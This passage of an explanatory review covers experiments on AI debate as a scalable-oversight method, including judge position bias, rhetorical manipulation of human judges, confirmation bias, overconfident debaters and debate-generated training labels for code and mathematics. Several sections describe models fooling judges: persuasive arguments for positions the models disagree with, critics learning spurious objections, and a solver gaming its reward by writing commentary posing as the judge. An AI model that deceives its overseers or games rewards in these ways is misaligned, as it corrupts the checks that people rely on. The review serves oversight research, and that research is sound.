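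Carro and colleagues take this as support for the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge may simply have shared the debaters' beliefs. It gave 24 verdicts per question on debates with simultaneous speeches, and on average 84.5% of them favored the same side, even though the models in every pair had each argued both sides. A judge that tossed a coin would average about 58%, because the more common result of 24 tosses usually comes up more than 12 times. Carro and colleagues infer that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role, but they did not measure those beliefs. If Claude 3.5 Haiku also thinks that trainers should not invent certifications, whoever defends that position, sincerely or not, will usually win.

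The prompts may have added to the effect, because they told debaters to convince the described judge, who favoured the side the model disagreed with. An argument written for a vindictive judge could easily fail with a neutral one.

Another test seemed to give the opposite result. GPT-5-chat compared arguments that a single model had written for and against that model's own view, without being told which was which. It rated the arguments against the model's view as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. They also contained slightly more attacks on the opponent. Carro and colleagues compare this to human lying, which takes effort and often produces longer, more elaborate stories, but they doubt how far the comparison applies to models. If the arguments against the model's view were longer, length bias could explain some of their higher ratings.

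The two results can both be true. A judge can vote for the side it agrees with and still find the other side's argument better written, and the verdicts and quality ratings came from different models. On this evidence, however, developers who rewarded the quality of an argument instead of the verdict would have favoured models that were arguing for positions they did not believe.

### The advantage of speaking second

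Carro and colleagues compared simultaneous debates, like those in the story experiment, with sequential ones, in which the second speaker reads its opponent's latest speech before writing its own. Over three rounds, the second speaker can answer all three of its opponent's speeches, while the first speaker can answer only two.

The judge favoured the second speaker in sequential debates. Each pair of models held 290 debates, and in five of the six pairs the second speaker won far more often than chance could explain. The exception was o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, where o3 won 76% of the debates.

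Swapping the order of the speeches can correct for a judge's position bias only if the debaters write them simultaneously. In the dispute about the egg, one debater might write that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain while the other writes that the air there is cold. Neither speech refers to the other, so a program can put either one first without changing the text.

In a sequential debate, the second speaker might respond to the first by asking why a thermometer in the pot reads only 90 °C if cold air is to blame. If that speech were moved to the front, it would answer a claim the judge had not read yet. Carro and colleagues therefore ran a new debate with the other model opening. Each model then has the better position equally often, which makes the comparison between them fair. But because the speeches are new, this method cannot separate a judge's preference for the later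 speech from the real benefit of an extra reply. Subtracting the same judge's position bias in simultaneous debates from the second speaker's advantage would give a rough estimate of that benefit.

Older model judges also favoured the last speaker. In *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, Liu, Liu and He (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on debates between people on debate.org, where readers had voted for a winner. In a set of debates where the last speaker had won the vote half the time, GPT-3.5 picked the last speaker in 64% of them when the sides were labelled A and B. GPT-4 leaned the same way. Separately, both models favoured whichever side the prompt named second when it asked for a verdict.

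The website's readers may also have preferred the last speaker. In the original, unbalanced data, the side opposing the motion often spoke last, and it won between 55% and 63% of the debates, depending on the number of rounds. Some of those wins may have been deserved, since the other side had no chance to answer the final speech.

### Rhetorical techniques in detective stories

Carro and colleagues had no answer key, so they could not tell whether an influence led the judge away from the truth. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, used four detective stories with known solutions. One side accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers had found most suspicious. Each side gave three speeches, first presenting selected facts, then making its case, then replying. Neither side could invent evidence,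 and the judges had not read the story.

The researchers then had a model use one of four techniques to rewrite one side's case and reply. They applied each technique to each side in turn for every story, in two versions, which gave 64 manipulated debates besides the four originals. The analysis covers 369 people, who each judged one debate and earned a bonus for choosing the side that accused the culprit.

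| Technique | What the manipulated side did | Shift towards that side (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Built its later speeches around the facts in its opening | +9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | Relied on a flawed inference, such as a false choice between two explanations | +7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Used legal or technical-sounding terms | +7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Extra length | Used more words and added a supporting reason | +11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
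| All four combined | | +8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

The combined shift is statistically significant, but none of the four techniques produces a significant shift on its own, because only 72 to 76 people judged each. The differences between the techniques could also easily be due to chance.

To see what the 8.6 points mean, take the share of people who chose the side that spoke first. It was 66.9% when that side used a technique and 49.7% when its opponent did. The shift is half the difference:

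$$\frac{66.9 - 49.7}{2} = 8.6$$

Measured against the original debates, this average effect comes entirely from techniques used by the side that spoke second. In the originals, 70.8% of people chose the side that spoke first. Giving that side a technique did not raise its share, but giving one to its opponent lowered it by 21 percentage points. The 70.8% is uncertain because only 72 people judged the originals.

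The experiment probably overstates how well a typical attempt at manipulation would work. Before recruiting people, Liu and colleagues tested every manipulated debate on six model judges. They kept a debate only if at least one model changed its verdict towards the manipulated side and none changed in the other direction. They regenerated each of the others until it met this condition.

The researchers also left the opponent's speeches as they were in the original debate, so nobody pointed out a fallacy or explained the jargon. This isolates the effect of the technique, but it removes the rebuttal that the case for debate depends on. The longer speeches contained an additional reason, so some of their effect may have been legitimate persuasion.

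After giving their verdicts, the participants said which side, if any, had argued in a biased way. Of those who had read a manipulated debate, 30% correctly named the manipulative side. They had voted for that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the rest. Spotting the technique may have made them harder to persuade, or people who had rejected a side may have been more likely to call it biased afterwards. They were no better than the rest at finding the culprit (52% compared with 51%). Half of the manipulated speeches accused the real culprit, so discounting them was as likely to reduce accuracy as to improve it.

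People who cited physical evidence in explaining their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other explanations. Most of this difference comes from a story about a stolen necklace, where the main clue was a set of heel marks in a carpet. In the story about a missing quarterback, people who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the others.

### Was it the order or the story?

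People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. In the original debates, the gap was wider, at 75% and 32%. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to speaking order because they had balanced the order, with the side accusing the culprit going first in two stories and second in the other two.

Four stories are too few to show whether speaking first helps the true side. Every version of a story kept the same order, so the true side spoke first in two stories and second in two different ones. Among people who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% and 66% in the first pair and 51% and 29% in the second. The second pair may just have been harder, perhaps because the innocent suspect looked guiltier. Running every story in both orders would separate the effect of order from that of difficulty.

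### Weaknesses that people and models share

The experiments by Carro and by Liu used different questions, formats and judges, so comparing their results directly reveals little about how people and models differ. In the screening step of the detective experiment, the six models judged the same debates as the people did, which allows a closer comparison. In the four original debates, the models chose the side that spoke second in 15 of 24 verdicts, while people chose the side that spoke first 71% of the time. The stories were equally difficult for both groups, so their difficulty cannot explain this difference.

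The models' lean is consistent with Carro and colleagues' finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku prefers the second speaker. However, the sample is small, and the models may have disagreed with people about the suspects rather than responded to the order. If debate.org readers did favour the last speaker, people don't consistently prefer the first.

Susceptibility to rhetoric is more likely to be a weakness that models and people share. Across the 64 manipulated debates, the models changed 97 of 384 verdicts, all towards the manipulated side. The selection rule guaranteed that direction, so these figures cannot show whether models are easier to manipulate than people. But the same debates also swayed people, which the selection rule did not guarantee.

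A debater trained to convince a model judge could learn techniques that also persuade people, in which case human spot checks would miss some of the judge's errors.

### Judges who already hold an opinion

Claude 3.5 Haiku's verdicts seemed to depend heavily on its own view of each question. People have strong views too, and *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested whether debate still helps them. In the study, 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics judged whether specific claims were true, such as the claim that home-made cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks.

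The participants gave an answer, took part in either a debate or a consultancy, and then answered again. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and had scientific sources to cite. Both formats lasted three rounds, and participants could ask questions. The consultant argued for the right answer about half the time.

| Participants | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
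|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Mainstream participants were 15.2 points more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy. For sceptics, the difference was 4.7 points and not statistically significant. Both groups gained about seven points from debate, but they responded differently to consultants. When a consultant wrongly contradicted a correct answer, mainstream participants gave up that answer 60% of the time and sceptics 39% of the time.

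Debate helped mostly by keeping people from abandoning correct answers. Mainstream participants went from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. But among people who started out at least 70% confident in a wrong answer, 33% changed to the right answer after a debate and 42% after a consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance.

Participants' confidence was also more informative after a debate than after consultancy, in which they heard a single adviser. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's stated probability and what turned out to be true. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% would score 0.25. The score was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, so participants did worse after consultancy than if they had always said 50%.

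The two groups began with almost the same accuracy, so their general views on the pandemic had little effect on how they judged these particular claims. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about people whose convictions directly favor the wrong answer.

In a second study, GPT-4o judged debates while role-playing people with the participants' backgrounds and beliefs. It was right 78.5% of the time when the debaters could read the judge's profile and 77.3% when they could not, so knowing the judge's opinions gave the side with the wrong answer no visible advantage. The models in Carro's experiment had used such knowledge to choose a side, but here the researchers assigned the sides, so one side always argued for the correct answer.

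### When the judge knows what the model thinks

In a debate with assigned sides, the judge need not know which answer the model would have given by itself. Real supervisors often will know, and they may trust the model. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) studied how well people check an answer that they know came from a model. Each of 106 freelancers worked through 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. They read GPT-4's answer, knowing that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

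GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. The participants were right 74% of the time without the list and 73% with it, so they would have done just as well by accepting every answer without checking it. When GPT-4 was wrong, their research made them more confident in its answer, with or without the list. They often explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. The list gave little guidance, since experts thought only 39% of its questions about the wrong answers would lead a layperson towards the right answer.

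Some increase in confidence is reasonable after a search that finds no problem. Suppose a search exposes 40% of GPT-4's errors and never casts doubt on a correct answer. Finding nothing should then raise a person's confidence from 75% to

$$\frac{0.75}{0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.6} = 83\%.$$

But confidence should drop to zero for the errors that the search exposes, so average confidence across all the wrong answers should fall from 75% to 0.6 × 83%, or 50%. In the experiment, it rose instead. This supports the researchers' diagnosis of confirmation bias, a tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, although GPT-4 was wrong on only 12 questions.

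More time could therefore make some judges worse. An earlier, longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), recommends testing whether extra time or computing power helps or hurts judges who start out wrong.

A debate opponent could supply the contradiction that these people failed to find. Recchia and colleagues tried only a minimal version of this, in a preliminary experiment with 192 people and GPT-3.5. Everyone could question the model, and half also read one argument for each answer, with no rebuttals. Those who read the arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, while GPT-3.5 alone was right 75% of the time. It is unclear whether a full debate would do better. The researchers knew of no published experiment in which any oversight method had helped human judges more than hearing a frontier model argue for the answer it had chosen.

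### Debaters who expect to win

If a debater could tell that it was losing, its own estimate of its chances might help a judge. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) collected such estimates from ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, in 60 three-round debates among them on six policy motions. After each speech, the model that gave it placed a private bet from 0 to 100 on its chance of winning.

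Only one side can win a debate, so the two bets should average about 50. They averaged 72.9 after the opening speeches and 83.3 after the final ones. In 61.7% of the debates, both final bets were above 75.

Motions that favor one side cannot explain this overconfidence. A panel of model judges picked the side opposing the motion about 70% of the time, so that side had some reason for confidence, but the side supporting the motion should then have bet about 30. Prasad and Nguyen also had models debate copies of themselves, so neither side had an advantage in ability.

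| Condition | Average bet after opening speech | Average bet after final speech |
|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9 | 83.3 |
| Copies of the same model | 64.1 | 75.2 |
| Copies, told that the chance is exactly 50% | 50.0 | 57.1 |
| Prompt to consider how the opponent could win | 67.0 | 70.1 |

Telling the models the correct odds made their opening bets accurate, but the average bet still rose during the debate. Asking them to think about how they might lose limited the rise to about three points. The timing may have contributed to the rise, because a model placed each bet after writing its own speech and before reading its opponent's for that round.

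People are overconfident too. American college debaters in an earlier study put their chance of winning at 65% on average, but their estimates varied far more than the models' did, so people seem to adjust more to the situation.

The bets were private, so they could not have swayed a judge. But on average, the models grew more certain with each speech, even though they heard the case against them. This is a problem for any form of debate that lets a debater concede, because conceding depends on noticing that the other side has the better case.

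## Debate as a source of training labels for code, logic and mathematics

Debate can also produce training labels. A strong model writes a solution to a problem, one or more debaters argue about it, and a weaker model judges whether it is correct. The verdict is the solution's reward. Early results were poor, but in later experiments in 2026, a critic made the verdicts more accurate when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message.

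### When both debaters are wrong

In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported mostly negative results. They had GPT-5-nano judge debates by GPT-5-mini, and Qwen3-4B judge debates by Qwen3-8B. The tasks were ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule for transforming coloured grids from a few examples, and Python problems from BigCodeBench+, their corrected version of a public benchmark. Either two models each defended a solution, or one model defended its solution against a critic. The models chose their own positions, and the judge could accept or reject every solution.

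Debate produced less accurate verdicts than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, equally accurate verdicts in four and more accurate verdicts in one. Showing the judge the solutions without any arguments usually worked at least as well as either format.

The worst results came from programming debates between two GPT-5-mini models. The judge accepted 30% of wrong solutions when it saw no arguments, 39% after consultancy and 90% after debate. When both solutions were wrong, it was right 62% of the time after consultancy and 11% after debate. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that two confident debaters who answer each other's objections give the impression that one of them must be right.

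The exception was a puzzle condition in which each debater wrote four versions of a speech and used the highest-scoring one. Accuracy there was 80.1% with debate and 75.0% with consultancy, compared with 72.6% and 78.0% without this selection. The improvement in debate gave the researchers some hope that training debaters would help.

The follow-up paper, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, attributes the 90% figure to faulty benchmark tasks. One task describes a series of dates that includes both the start and the end, so 1 to 10 January should give ten dates, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote code that produced ten, and the judge accepted it, but it failed the test. A later review found problems in 646 of the benchmark's 1,140 original tasks, far more than the first clean-up had found. Some of the judge's apparent mistakes may therefore have been correct verdicts.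 But faulty programming tests cannot explain the whole result, because at least three of debate's 11 losses were on the puzzles.

### A solution and a critic

The follow-up uses a single solution in every debate. The generator writes the solution, and a critic (a copy of the same model) reasons about it and decides whether to agree. Both then give two rounds of speeches, writing simultaneously, and the judge marks the solution correct or incorrect. In the matching consultancy, the generator defends the same solution alone. Two shorter formats omit the speeches. In one, the judge sees only the solution, and in the other, the judge also sees the critic's opening message.

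The paper covered 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of ARC-AGI. In June, *When does debate help a weak judge?* by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal added more than 700 olympiad mathematics problems. In every pairing of debater and judge on code and puzzles, the debater could solve more problems than the judge.

The researchers measured the verdicts with macro-F1. For one class, such as correct solutions, the F1 score is

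$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ counts the solutions that the judge rightly puts in the class, $FP$ those it wrongly puts there and $FN$ those it misses. Macro-F1 is the average of the scores for correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge has to do well on both. A judge that accepted every puzzle solution by Claude Opus 4.6 would be right 60.8% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

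| Task | Debater and judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and first critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
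| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Debate clearly beat consultancy in five of the eight rows, but in mathematics part of its lead came from consultancy making the judges worse. The gpt-oss judge did as well with the solution alone as after a full debate, so only four rows show a benefit from adding a critic.

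On code and puzzles, debate helped mainly because it led judges to accept fewer wrong solutions, which matters for training because every accepted mistake earns a reward. The paper's error counts imply that the Qwen3.5-35B judge accepted 61% of wrong programs after consultancy and 33% after debate. On the puzzles, acceptance of wrong solutions fell from 49% to 22% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 70% to 47% for Opus 4.5. The judges did not reject more correct solutions after debate.

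The mathematics results are also limited because the label depends only on the final answer. In pilot debates, models often reached the right answer through nonsensical reasoning. A critic that correctly exposes such reasoning may lead the judge to reject an answer that the benchmark counts as correct.

### How able the judge has to be

Elasky and colleagues describe a minimum ability, which varies by subject, that a judge needs before debate helps. A judge's skill at solving the problems does not seem to determine whether it meets this minimum. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles by itself but gained a great deal from debate, while gpt-oss-20B could solve 59% of the programming problems and gained nothing.

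The difference between the critic's accuracy and the judge's was a better guide. The paper compares them by macro-F1, but its error counts give the same pattern in plain accuracy:

| Task and debater | Critic | Judge, solution only | Judge, full debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.9% | 75.8% | 91.7% |
| Puzzles, Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 63.0% | 80.7% |
| Code, Qwen3.5-122B | 89.4% | 78.3% | 87.9% |
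| Code, gpt-oss-120B | 79.8% | 83.3% | 83.1% |
| Code, Qwen3.5-35B | 76.4% | 74.9% | 77.6% |

In the first three rows, the critic was at least 11 points more accurate than the judge, and debate brought the judge close to the critic's accuracy. In the last two rows, the critic had little or nothing to add. All the debater models were better at checking solutions than at producing them, including those whose critiques did not help, so this advantage alone is not enough to make critiques useful.

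A judge can also be strong enough not to need a critic. The researchers had Qwen3.5-122B, which was also the debater model, rejudge the programming debates. They also tried a simpler judging prompt that left out the instructions to distrust the generator's defence and look for a concrete failing case.

| Judge and prompt | Consultancy | Debate | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 |
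| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 |

A better judge or prompt raised the score with consultancy but hardly changed the score with debate. About half of the original 14-point gain therefore came from a prompt that hurt the smaller judge when it had no critic. The prompt's sceptical instructions seem to have encouraged that judge to invent bugs. In one debate, it rejected a correct program for an indexing error that the previous line of code made impossible.

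The paper covers only five pairings, so the researchers treat their account of when debate helps as a hypothesis. They recommend testing the critic and the judge on a small labelled sample before using debate on a new kind of task.

### Checking a critique or taking it as testimony

The critic's advantage doesn't help if the judge ignores it. Elasky and colleagues distinguish judges that treat a critique as a claim to verify from judges that treat it as testimony, summarising it and weighing it against the other side without examining the solution.

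One programming task was to build a tree with $n$ nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number $s$. The generator's program reported that this was impossible only if $s$ was less than $n$, but the smallest achievable sum is $2n-1$. When the judge saw only the solution, it worked through the examples in the problem statement and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out the correct minimum. The judge then tried $n=3$ and $s=3$, found that even the flattest tree gives $3+1+1=5$, and rejected the program.

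A gpt-oss judge failed on a simpler problem. The program was right for every positive input but printed 4 for an input of 0, where the correct answer is 1. The critic identified this case, although it misstated what the program would print. The judge responded with a table of checks that included a special rule for 0, which the program did not contain, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

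The researchers had Claude Opus review transcripts of both right and wrong verdicts to measure how often judges did their own checking. The rates they reported are for the right verdicts. In the three pairings that benefited from debate, the judge did its own checking in 91% to 100% of debates with right verdicts. For gpt-oss on code, the rate was 82% after consultancy and 31% after debate. For the smallest Qwen judge, it was 67% after consultancy and 53% after debate. No person verified Claude's classifications.

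The June post casts doubt on whether the judge checked solutions independently. The Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall (the share of solutions in a class that it labels correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong, and the researchers conclude that the judge was probably rubber-stamping the critic's view. The same judge had supposedly checked the solution in 98% of the reviewed debates that it decided correctly, but that figure excludes wrong verdicts, including any in which the judge worked through a false objection and believed it. Critics also tend to be wrong on harder problems, where the judge would do worse anyway.

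Two features of the design could make a judge more likely to follow the critic. The critic's speech came after the generator's in every simultaneous round, so a judge that favours the later speaker would favour the critic. The judge and critic also came from the same model family, so they may share blind spots. After a reader raised this concern, the researchers said they would test judges from other families.

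### Why the first message was enough

In the three pairings that benefited on code and puzzles, judges gave the same verdict on 94% to 99% of solutions whether they saw the whole debate or only the solution and the critic's opening message. That message already contained the critic's view of the solution and the main reason for it. Later speeches mostly continued the same argument, and judges that had accepted or checked the objection rarely changed their verdicts.

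Giving the judge more text did not alone explain the benefit. On code, adding a second consultant with its own solution did not significantly improve the Qwen3.5-35B judge's macro-F1 and lowered the smaller Qwen judge's. For the larger Qwen pairing, a single critique also used about half as many tokens per problem as a full debate.

Extra rounds had also brought no benefit in the story experiments, but there each side's opening speech could include quotations that the judge could not otherwise see. Here the judge could see the whole problem. The result concerns the accuracy of the judge's verdicts when the debaters are untrained, and the researchers leave open whether rebuttals would be useful during training.

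### Does the F1 score favour debate?

A commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that macro-F1 rewards balanced verdicts. Consultancy makes judges more likely to accept a solution, so debate could score higher just by making them accept fewer solutions, even if the verdicts under both methods were random.

Suppose half the solutions are correct and a judge guesses without reading them. The table shows how its scores depend on the share it accepts.

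| Share accepted at random | F1, correct solutions | F1, incorrect solutions | Macro-F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 50% |
| 100% | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 50% |

The commenter gave 0.18 as the macro-F1 of a judge that guesses at random and accepts 90% of solutions. The correct value is 0.40, but the objection still holds, because this judge scores lower than one that accepts half the solutions, even though it is no less accurate.

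Elasky and colleagues accepted that a judge's acceptance rate can affect its macro-F1 score, and calculated the size of this effect for the larger Qwen pairing on code, where 73.7% of solutions were correct. The judge accepted 79.0% of solutions after debate and 86.4% after consultancy. Random guessing at those rates would give macro-F1 scores of 0.498 and 0.487, a difference of about one point, whereas the measured difference was 14 points.

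They also recalculated the results with Youden's J, which adds the share of correct solutions accepted to the share of incorrect ones rejected and subtracts one. Random guessing scores zero on average, whatever its acceptance rate. On balanced accuracy, the average of the same two shares, it scores 50%, also regardless of acceptance rate. The table shows debate's gain over consultancy in percentage points.

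| Task and debater | Macro-F1 | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro | +14.0 | +10.8 | +14.0 |
| Puzzles, Claude Opus 4.6 | +15.8 | +10.9 | +13.1 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-122B | +14.1 | +7.6 | +14.3 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-122B | +15.5 | +2.5 | +6.3 |
| Mathematics, gpt-oss-120B | +6.4 | +5.0 | +5.8 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-35B | +3.4 | +1.5 | +2.3 |
| Code, gpt-oss-120B | +1.4 | +1.3 | +1.1 |
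| Code, Qwen3.5-35B | −0.2 | +0.6 | −0.7 |

The gains in the first five rows are statistically significant on both accuracy measures, so balance alone cannot explain them. Their apparent size still depends on the measure. For Qwen3.5-122B in mathematics, the gain in macro-F1 is one of the biggest in the table, but the judge gave the right verdict only 2.5 points more often.

### An opponent or a better grader?

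The same commenter argued that a critic free to choose its stance is not an adversary, because it reasons about the solution first and then reports its conclusion. In the commenter's view, this makes the system more like an elaborate grader than a debate, and research on scalable oversight should test the adversarial case.

Elasky and colleagues agreed that their protocol is collaborative. They had let the critic choose to make the comparison with consultancy fair, since their consultant never has to defend an answer it considers wrong. For future training, they proposed rewarding one side and penalising the other when the two sides disagree. If the two sides agree, neither would receive a reward, and both would receive a penalty if the solution was wrong. They also plan to test a zero-sum version.

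The results considerably strengthen the objection. With debate, the judge was about as accurate as the critic, and rebuttals did not improve the judge's accuracy. A developer who trusted the critic could therefore use its verdict directly. The judge matters when the critic might mislead it, but these experiments gave the critic no reason to do so, so they provide little evidence about whether a lie is harder to tell than to refute.

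### Training on the verdicts

Elasky and colleagues have not trained a model on their labels. Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters on a judge's verdicts, but the debaters defended assigned answers, so the training improved their arguments rather than their solutions. The closest test of training on debate labels is a Google DeepMind experiment from August 2026. Kenton and colleagues trained a model to solve mathematics problems and rewarded its critic for making a weaker judge doubt the solutions.

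Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% with the judge alone, 74.7% with the critic, and 77.3% for a model trained with an answer key, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Without a critic, accuracy later fell while the rewards kept rising, and by late in training almost every solution contained commentary written as if by the judge or a critic. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability may matter more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

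When the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning, letting the solver reply to the critic made the verdicts more reliable and the solver more accurate. With the normal judge, replies did not help.

The DeepMind team accepts that its critic may lie. The team writes in a summary of the work that it would deploy only the solver's first answer, so the critic's honesty matters only if it affects that answer. Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent experiment in which training with a critic also improved solutions to easier mathematics problems, even though the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections.

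It is less clear whether the critic needs training too. In preliminary runs at DeepMind, critics that did not learn alongside the solver gave results no better than having no critic. But Arcadia Alignment, a research group, found little benefit from improving the critic in an imitation of training that uses less compute. Its researchers generated many solutions and critiques with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and selected those that a weaker judge scored highest. On programming problems, selecting solutions with the judge alone favoured convincing but wrong ones, and adding a critic corrected this. Selecting stronger critiques as well made almost no difference.

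Arcadia Alignment used only 28 questions in its main tests and acknowledges that it may not have optimised the solutions hard enough for a better critic to matter. Selection, like the best-of-N sampling in the story experiment, also cannot show what a solver might learn to write during training to get past a fixed critic.
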